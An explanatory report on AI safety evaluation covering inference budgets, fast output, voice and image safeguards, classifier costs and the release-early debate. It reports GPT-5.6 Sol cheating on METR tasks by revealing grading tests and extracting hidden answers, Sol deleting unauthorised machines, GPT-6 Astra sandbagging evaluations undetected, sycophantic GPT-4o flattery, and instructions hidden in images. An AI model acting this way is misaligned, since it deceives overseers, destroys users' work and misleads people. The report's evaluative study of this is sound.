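An inference budget is the amount of computation, often counted in tokens, that a model may use on a task. With a bigger budget, a model can plan for longer, check its work, recover from mistakes and try again. Suppose it has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success rises from 5% with one attempt to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20, with no change to its weights. Extra attempts help most when the model can tell whether it has succeeded, as it usually can with a break-in.

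In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

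AISI describes a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times between those figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. A company might apply special safeguards to any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time. If it tested this model with 10 million tokens, the model would score about 17.5% and the safeguards would not apply. They would apply if it tested with more than about 14 million.

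The effect seems to be larger for newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's earlier results from cyber tasks. Each model had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main tests. When its working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and carried on, and it could submit an answer up to 999 times. The model learned after each submission whether it was right in one version, but had to judge for itself in the other.

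Scores in mathematics, command-line work and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising as token budgets grew well beyond what published tests normally allow (usually 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam), but extra tokens helped little in medicine. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, both by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

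AISI also measures this effect by how long tasks take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could solve cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million, it could solve tasks of about four hours. The best models went from about two hours to 14. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also reports that progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Although newer models did better on average, they did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks.

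Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has asked which inference budget a safety evaluation should use if a model's ability depends on that budget. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at a 2026 machine learning conference, Brown proposed reporting performance as a curve across inference budgets and updating safety policies to account for realistic heavy use.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published graphs that plot the model's score on three sets of cyber tasks against the number of tokens it wrote. They show how steeply the score climbs and whether it is still climbing where the test stops. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on the model's capability because longer runs could bring out more. When deciding to rate Sol below Critical, OpenAI used a separate test in which the model worked on real software for days, but it described the test's budget only as high.

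mtslive, in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, was suspicious of one of these curves. Sol's line was still rising where it ended, a little below the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose cyber abilities had worried the US government. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could start from the threshold and work backwards to a budget. mtslive admits to not knowing whether OpenAI did this. The fact that OpenAI published the whole curve counts somewhat against it, because a single score would have hidden the upward slope.

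One answer to Brown's question is to test at least as far as an attacker could afford to go. That is not very expensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 works, each success costs $200, which almost any criminal could afford.

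AISI itself keeps raising the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. This is more thorough, but that point may never come, since some recent models still improved at over 100 million tokens. It also makes testing take longer. If a model writes a tenth of a 50-million-token budget and reads the rest, it has to write 5 million tokens, which takes almost 26 hours at 54 tokens per second. Evaluators can run many tasks in parallel, but with only three working days, they could barely see the results of one round before they had to finish the next.

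### The same model at 14 times the speed

OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second instead of about 54, which shortens those 26 hours to less than two. Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 31 minutes at standard speed and a little over 2 minutes on Ultrafast.

There is a good argument that Ultrafast needs no new safety tests. Cerebras says the weights and reasoning settings are unchanged, so if Sol cannot write a working attack with 10 million tokens at standard speed, it should not be able to with 10 million on Ultrafast. A test with a token limit therefore applies to both speeds. An attacker could already produce as many tokens per hour by running 14 standard copies at once.

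Running more copies of a model is an imperfect substitute for higher output speed. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model acts on a computer and each step builds on earlier ones. A break-in is usually the second kind of task, because the attacker has to get into one machine before exploring the next. Higher output speed shortens that whole sequence, but 14 copies that all start from the beginning will not get through it 14 times sooner.

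Faster output also weakens any limit set in hours. For one set of cyber tasks, OpenAI stopped GPT-5.6 after two hours in one version and six in another. A model writing without pause for six hours would produce about 1.2 million tokens at standard speed and 16 million on Ultrafast. Whole tasks speed up less than writing does. Cerebras measured a factor of 5.6 on professional work, which would still make six hours on Ultrafast equal to about 34 at standard speed. That is about two and a half doublings, so if each doubling added 5.4 points, as in the earlier example, the success rate would rise by about 13 points within the same six hours.

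Real deadlines work like those time limits. If a security team needs four hours to notice and shut out an intruder, the intruder in effect has a four-hour limit, and a faster attacker gets more done in that time. Defenders can use faster models too. OpenAI's staff already use Ultrafast to read logs and prepare repairs while a system is failing, though engineers still decide what to deploy. Which side gains more probably depends on how much of the defense has to wait for a person.

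Faster models also leave users less time to stop accidents. OpenAI describes a case in which a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down work in progress and stopped only after the user objected. If the user had looked away for one minute, the model could have written about 3,200 tokens at standard speed, or 45,000 on Ultrafast. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model on long coding tasks, but nobody can read 45,000 tokens a minute. Users of a fast service therefore have to rely more on limits set in advance, such as requiring approval before any deletion.

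OpenAI appears to have published no safety tests specific to Ultrafast. Its August 2026 announcement covered uses, early customers and hardware. The GPT-5.6 system card, which OpenAI updated earlier that month, does not mention the service or give the output speed used in the six-hour runs. OpenAI may have tested Ultrafast privately, or decided that results for the same weights were enough. It also limited the preview to selected customers, which lowers the risk. But results for the same weights show only what the model can do with a given number of tokens. To learn what it can do in an hour, or before a supervisor reacts, someone would have to repeat the timed tests at full speed.

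Fast inference can also help testers. In Cerebras' testing, Sol on Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in just over 11 hours, according to tbreak. Cerebras reported a 6.9-fold speedup on that exam, which implies that the standard service would have taken more than three days. An evaluator with a week's access could use the time saved to repeat runs or raise the budget. Developers could make short testing windows less limiting by routinely offering outside evaluators their fastest service.

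### When the model cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model often cheated, which more days or more tokens would not have solved. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

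The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's abilities, because it might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with abilities it may not have.

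METR still reached a judgment from other evidence. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, so METR did not believe it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI, the company under review, thus supplied some of the evidence, and it also had the right to approve METR's text before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

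More time would have helped a little, because METR could have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and run the tasks again. But OpenAI thinks the cheating may come from training that makes the model more persistent, in which case the model might look for other loopholes.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught a number of incidents, and OpenAI had shared them, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding misbehavior, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

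OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use after release for signs of misbehavior, which takes significant computing power.

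## What risks come with live voice and images, and can they be checked in real time?

Another program can check a chatbot's full written answer before the user sees it. In a spoken conversation, the user hears each word moments after the model produces it, so a check that finishes half a second late can stop only the speech that follows.

Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at once, leave the least time for safety checks. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes one that processes sound in 80-millisecond slices and has to finish each one in that time. If each slice took 90 milliseconds, the model would fall 7.5 seconds behind for every minute of audio. A safety check that runs as one of the model's own steps has to fit into the same 80 milliseconds. A slower check has to run alongside the model, and the user may hear the words before the check finishes.

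### Checking before, during or after speech

Suppose a model gives a 50-word reply at 150 words a minute, so the reply lasts 20 seconds. The first 20 words are harmless and the last 30 break the developer's rules. The checking program needs to see ten forbidden words to recognize the problem, and then half a second to compute. The model produces speech only as fast as it plays. With these invented figures, the designs compare as follows:

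| Design | Added delay before the first word | Forbidden words the user hears |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply before speaking | 20.5 seconds | 0 |
| Check before speaking, holding the sound back by ten words | 4.5 seconds | 0 |
| Check while speaking | None | About 11 |
| Review after the call | None | 30 |

Holding back ten words of speech to check them adds about 4.5 seconds of delay, almost as much as ChatGPT's first voice mode had with GPT-4. A model that generates speech four times as fast as it plays could cut that to 1.5 seconds. But a full-duplex model, which listens while it speaks, has to keep reacting to the user, so it can't prepare far ahead.

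The harm the 11 words can do depends on their content. Instructions for making a weapon are of little use if they break off after 11 words, but a threat, or a sentence in a stolen voice, can do harm in five. Reviewing calls afterwards lets the developer ban repeat abusers and fix the model, but it comes too late to protect the person who was on the call.

A system has more time to check the user's words, because it can start while the user is still talking. For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI ran its existing moderation program on a transcript of the user's speech and blocked the reply if the user had asked for erotic or violent content.

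### The voice risks OpenAI found in GPT-4o

More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for problems in GPT-4o before and after its launch. One problem was that, in rare cases, the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. A fraudster could use the same ability to impersonate someone from a short recording. OpenAI therefore allowed only preset voices, which it had made with actors, and added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset during the conversation and blocks the output if they differ.

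OpenAI reported that the classifier's recall, the share of real cases it catches, was 1.0 in every language. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. If the model used a wrong voice in 96 English test conversations, the classifier would raise 100 alarms, catching all 96 cases and interrupting four conversations in which nothing was wrong.

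Precision also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose OpenAI had tested 2,000 conversations, half of them with a wrong voice. A precision of 0.96 would then mean about 42 false alarms among the 1,000 normal conversations. At that rate, a million ordinary calls would produce about 42,000 false alarms. If only 100 of those calls had a wrong voice, about one alarm in 420 would be correct. OpenAI did not report the mix in its test set, so the 0.96 is a poor guide to precision in daily use. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

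The perfect recall has a similar weakness. A classifier that catches every one of 300 test cases could still miss up to about 1% of cases in general.

The next two risks concern what a model might infer from a voice. GPT-4o might name a stranger from a recording, which would help with surveillance, or guess at traits such as intelligence or religion that nobody can hear. OpenAI trained it to refuse both, but to answer questions about accents cautiously. It was still supposed to attribute famous quotations, so a stranger reciting the opening of the Gettysburg Address should get the answer "Abraham Lincoln". The share of correct responses rose between an early version and the released one:

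| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the source of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds properly to questions about sensitive traits | 60% | 84% |

The released model still got about one question in six about sensitive traits wrong.

The last risk on the list was disallowed speech, meaning spoken answers that OpenAI's rules would forbid in writing. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech and found that 93% of GPT-4o's replies were safe, compared with 95% in text. The model also behaved about equally safely with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. But the test speech was synthetic and lacked the noise and cross-talk of a real call. Both OpenAI and outside testers found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. Interruptions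 matter more now that full-duplex products let people talk over the model.

Testers also worried that false claims would be more convincing in an expressive voice. OpenAI tested this with more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. AI audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker did, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as human ones. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later.

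### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of tests. One used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, with personal details filtered out. The other used difficult prompts that OpenAI wrote based on its safety policies and turned into speech. The table gives scores for Advanced Voice Mode, the older product, followed by GPT-Live. A score of 1 is the safest possible.

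| Category | Real prompts, full version | Real prompts, mini version | Synthetic prompts, full version | Synthetic prompts, mini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
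| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |

OpenAI tested two more categories with synthetic prompts only. On gore, the full version's score rose from 0.61 to 0.97 and the mini version's from 0.80 to 0.96. On hate, the full version's score rose from 0.87 to 1.00 and the mini version's from 0.82 to 0.98.

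These scores don't measure how often harm occurs in use, because OpenAI built the real-prompt tests around cases that the old voice mode had handled badly and aimed the synthetic ones at areas where it expected trouble. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a prompt this hard, a score of 0.82 would mean a bad response to such a prompt in about one conversation in 5,600.

The choice of prompts also favors the new model. If two equally safe models fail on different prompts, and a tester gives both models the prompts that the first one failed, the second will look safer. Some of GPT-Live's improvement on the real prompts may come from this effect, although the jump from 0.60 to 0.94 is probably too large to come from it alone.

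The dip in the emotional reliance score, from 0.88 to 0.82, is therefore more interesting than its size suggests, because it goes against that bias. OpenAI says the dip was not statistically significant. Under a standard test, a gap this large would be significant with about 270 prompts per model, so OpenAI probably used fewer. GPT-Live may handle emotional reliance slightly worse than its predecessor or about equally well.

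GPT-Live's score for the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real users bring longer histories, ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to steer the model. Emotional reliance tends to build up over many conversations, so the real recordings are probably more informative. On those recordings, the mini version, which is the default for all non-paying users, stayed at 0.78.

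OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack the models with all the surrounding safeguards switched off, to see what the models' own training could withstand. The first round, held before the models had any safety training, showed that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the models already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation. Two more rounds followed as OpenAI improved the training, and OpenAI reports that the fixes held up. The testers also tried child-like voices, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI published no success rates for any round, so outsiders can't judge how well the models resisted the attacks.

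### Does talking aloud make people more dependent?

OpenAI expected voice to lead to more emotional use, and its own data seemed to support this. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on 398,707 conversations from late 2024. Most of the emotional cues they looked for, such as users seeking support, appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues.

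Quick replies do not seem to explain why emotional cues are more common in voice conversations than in text. The cues were slightly more common in the slow, three-model voice mode than in the much faster GPT-4o mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that users were not yet used to the new mode. People who want to talk about their feelings may also prefer speaking to typing, in which case voice attracts emotional conversations without causing them.

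To separate these explanations, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether the topic was personal, non-personal or open. Participants used it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages in all.

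Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who used the chatbot for longer did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. This trial cannot show which explanation is right, because participants were randomly assigned a type of chat but chose how long to use it.

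Phang and colleagues reported more favorably on the same trial, finding that voice was associated with better well-being after they controlled for how long people used it. That comparison is less reliable because the type of voice can itself change how long people talk. Participants with equal usage in different groups may therefore differ in other ways, which partly removes the benefit of random assignment.

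The trial also could not show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because every participant used one. The analysis included 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others left surveys or daily tasks unfinished. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop. GPT-4o took turns, while GPT-Live makes listening sounds while the user speaks, as a friend might. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites the trial's null result to argue that researchers should study whether a voice sounds more human separately from whether it changes people's lives.

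A follow-up, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compared whom the same 981 people wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after the four weeks, which the first analysis had not done. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics.

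The topics people discussed mattered, and a product that is pleasant to confide in could gradually replace some human conversations even if its users feel no lonelier after a month. However, the shift was in what people said they preferred, and Shi and colleagues did not set out to study voice.

Other research on AI companions is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through less contact with people, but its participants were not randomly assigned. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

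### Stepping in during a call

GPT-Live's safeguards mostly work while the model is speaking, with further review afterwards. Programs check both the user's words and the model's during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the product can steer the reply elsewhere, cut it off, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help as on-screen text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call, according to OpenAI. Separate monitors watch for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI can degrade the service for repeat abusers or take action against their accounts.

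Having a range of responses makes errors less harmful. If a false alarm only puts a helpline number on the screen, the conversation can continue, so OpenAI can make that alarm sensitive and reserve hanging up for clearer cases. But OpenAI has not reported how quickly the checks react or how many words users typically hear before one takes effect, figures that would show how much harm gets through.

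GPT-Live passes hard requests to a stronger model, whose safety training and safeguards apply to that work. OpenAI's internal safety group judged that GPT-Live could not plausibly reach the "High" risk level on its own. GPT-Live also cannot run code, which limits what it could do in a cyberattack. The most dangerous knowledge therefore has to come from the stronger model.

This arrangement also eases the timing problem. The background model returns text, and the user is already waiting several seconds for it, so a developer could check the whole text before GPT-Live speaks any of it. If the check added half a second to a six-second search, the user would hardly notice.

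However, the background model may work from a transcript, where a child's request looks the same as an adult's. If safety depends on who is speaking, the voice model has to detect that and pass the information to the background model.

### Does safety training carry over to speech and images?

Developers do much of their safety training in text, but their models' refusals of plainly harmful requests seem to carry over to speech fairly well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave eight models and variants the same requests in text and speech, in English and Chinese. The models refused about as often in both, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often. In a smaller comparison, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic replies to speech, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more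 toxic replies to text.

The models protected secrets less well in speech than in writing. Wang and colleagues asked them to repeat, save or reformat information such as account numbers and software passwords. Gemini 3 Pro revealed the secret in 24% of written cases and about 80% of spoken ones. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 98% of the sensitive items in clear English speech but still revealed 89% of them.

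The largest failures came when the words were harmless and only the sound signaled a risk. In one test, a child's voice asked how to use a power drill on a wall. GPT-4o's audio model answered every such request as if an adult had asked. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, took the child's voice into account 49% of the time. When the researchers wrote "the speaker is a child" next to the question, strong text models responded appropriately in up to 92.5% of cases.

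| Sound that should change the answer | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Strong text models, told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0% | 40% | 93% |
| Angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool | 0% | 16% | 89% |
| Slurred speech | 3% | 76% | 100% |
| Child audible in the background | 0% | 43% | 100% |

(The figures show how often a model acknowledged the sound and either added a warning or declined.)

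When asked directly, frontier models could usually tell that a speaker was a child. They did not otherwise use this cue, even though their instructions said that voices and background sounds might matter. Most of the speech was synthetic, but using human recordings changed the results by only about three percentage points.

Fairness was also worse with voice than with text. Gemini 3 Pro avoided an unjustified judgment about criminality in 97% of English cases when the descriptions of two people differed only in a written demographic label, but in 28% when only the voices differed.

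The results expose a weakness in safeguards that read transcripts, as GPT-4o's moderation program did, because they cannot react to a sound that the transcript leaves out. The test is arguably too strict, since some children can safely be told how a drill works, and a model that reacts to every high voice would patronize many adults. The models tested are also older than GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live.

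Images present the opposite problem, because they can add words the user never typed. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reviews research that found models may comply with a harmful request inside a picture when they would refuse the same request in typed form. Safety training on text alone did not fix this. Slight changes to an image can also make a model less likely to refuse. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) converted 972 requests into 24 combinations of text, images, sound and video, and found that in most models, safeguards were weakest when sound and pictures were combined.

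A live video assistant receives that combination. Its camera also picks up text that other people wrote on signs, screens and papers, some of which could contain instructions meant for the model. Developers therefore need to train models to treat words in a picture as information about the scene, and to follow only the user. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in how models handle software tools. Models refused unsafe instructions much less often when the instructions appeared in a tool's output than when the user gave them.

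### What the checks cost

Safety classifiers used to require more computation. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for dangerous requests and answers, added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the added computation and refusals limited its use in products. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1% to the computation.

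Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very small classifier, called a "probe", reads the numbers inside the model as it runs, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the compute used for an answer and the stronger classifier adds 20%. If the probe passes on 5% of exchanges, the two stages together add an average of 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%.

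Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a large model takes over when the probe is uncertain. Google found that sending the large model too many cases can increase errors as well as costs, because it is sometimes wrong where the probe was right.

At 1%, computation is no longer much of a commercial obstacle. False alarms could be a bigger one, especially in a live call. If each exchange independently had a 0.38% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 11% of calls with 30 exchanges would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. If every alarm ended the call, a chemist would find such a product almost unusable by voice, while most people would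 never notice the classifier. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but take more computation.

Anthropic's figures measure computation, not delay. A check that uses little computation still slows the product if speech has to wait for it, while one that uses a lot adds no wait if it runs in parallel on other chips. Adding 300 milliseconds to a written answer that takes ten seconds would make no commercial difference, but adding it to Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds would bring the pause to 0.69 seconds, beyond the point at which listeners in conversation experiments began to expect an unwelcome answer.

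Developers of voice products therefore have a strong commercial reason to run safety checks while the model speaks. GPT-Live does this, and the growth in ChatGPT's voice use since its launch suggests that the safeguards have not put many people off. Because the reply starts before the checks finish, users sometimes hear the beginning of an answer that the product then cuts short.

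## Is it safer to release early and often or to hold models back?

Tests before release miss some faults, and live checks can act too late to block the beginning of a bad answer, so developers discover some of a model's behavior only once people use it. They can still choose how many people get the model first, who they are, and how long everyone else waits.

OpenAI favors iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models early so that developers and society learn from real use. Critics of this policy want companies to wait longer before releasing the most powerful models, and some want companies to build those models more slowly.

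### OpenAI's case for small steps

In 2019 OpenAI initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. At the time, according to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in one leap. Developers who expect a leap can only rehearse for it, and they have reason to treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, releasing each model helps developers prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

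Much of the debate is about what developers can learn only from real use. If a fault appears in one in 100,000 conversations, tests before release could easily miss it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases on the first day.

Those cases also happen to 1,000 people. If the developer started with 1% of its users, it would still expect ten cases on the first day, enough to find the fault at a hundredth of the harm. So this reasoning supports releasing early, but not to everyone at once. It also assumes that someone will notice ten bad conversations among a million, and that what they learn will apply to the next model. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

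OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition lets people and governments understand the technology, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are still low. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that society has to contend with each new level of ability, and that this takes time.

Small steps give people that time only if they come slowly enough. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about ten new flagships while a school spent a year agreeing on rules for AI in homework. Splitting an advance into ten releases makes each one easier to absorb, but the school still has only a year to absorb all ten.

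Another worry is the sudden jump in capability when a company releases a model it has long withheld. A company keeping pace with the recent trend on Epoch AI's general index would raise its public score by about 1.3 points per release if it released a model every 35 days, but by 14 points in a day if it waited a year between releases.

But the jump builds up only if the company keeps improving its models while it withholds them. The argument therefore counts against delaying releases and hardly at all against slowing development. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise to very powerful AI, is easier to make safe.

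Altman adds the political argument that wide access keeps a handful of companies from controlling the most powerful AI. This holds only if those companies don't keep much stronger models for themselves.

OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company says it might test the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

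### The case for holding back

The fear about GPT-2 was "misplaced", as Altman now says, but one harmless model is weak evidence about much stronger ones. A company can switch off a chatbot within a day, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded or instructions for making a pathogen that somebody has copied. This is a strong objection to early release when the model gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere and its safeguards cannot reliably stop them.

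Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's post on safety and alignment subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That might be a reasonable default for harms a company can reverse, but evidence of irreversible harm could appear only when the harm occurs.

In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, questions the premise of continuous progress and asks what "continuous" means. MIRI also argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, which the company should have to prove. The word "continuous" is vague, since progress could be smooth and still too fast for anyone to learn from one model before the next arrives.

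Releases may also pressure rivals to release their own models. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. The burst of releases in early September 2026 fits this worry but doesn't prove it, because each developer may have planned its date months earlier. This objection to early release holds only if rivals would have moved more slowly had the first company waited.

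Some problems, especially those that build up over months, become visible only after millions of people have used a product. Emotional dependence on a voice assistant is a plausible example. A small first release would not reveal it unless the developer followed the same users for long enough.

Researchers also struggle to keep up with frequent releases. The four-week trial of ChatGPT's effect on loneliness lasted almost as long as the gap between OpenAI's flagship models, and GPT-Live has since largely replaced the voice mode used in the trial. How much this matters depends on how differently the new product behaves. Findings about people who confide in a chatbot may still apply several models later, while a measured rate of unsafe answers may be out of date after one update.

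### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update changed the model's post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

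Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest correction scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the correction scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

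Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. But the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It went with the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

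The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the reversal was complete about four days after the rollout finished. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

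OpenAI said its tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch the sycophantic behavior, and that it had not fully recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also had not announced the update prominently, because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behavior problems block a release even when its metrics were good, and to sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

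Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that two days of public use exposed a problem the whole review process had missed, that OpenAI reversed the update within days, and that the episode led to a new test for later models. Critics can reply that OpenAI's testers had sensed the problem, and that holding the update for another week would have done little harm. Reversing an update also doesn't undo what users have already done with the chatbot's encouragement, such as sending a resignation letter.

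Both readings overlook that the A/B test was itself a small early release to real users, which is what a cautious developer is supposed to do. It gave the wrong result because it measured whether people liked the replies. A larger group or a longer wait with the same measurements would probably have given the same result. OpenAI needed a test that measured the right thing, or more willingness to act on a doubt it could not yet measure.

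### Giving defenders the model first

A company can also give a new model early to people who will use it for defense. This resembles a long-standing practice in software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits, typically 90 days, before publishing it.

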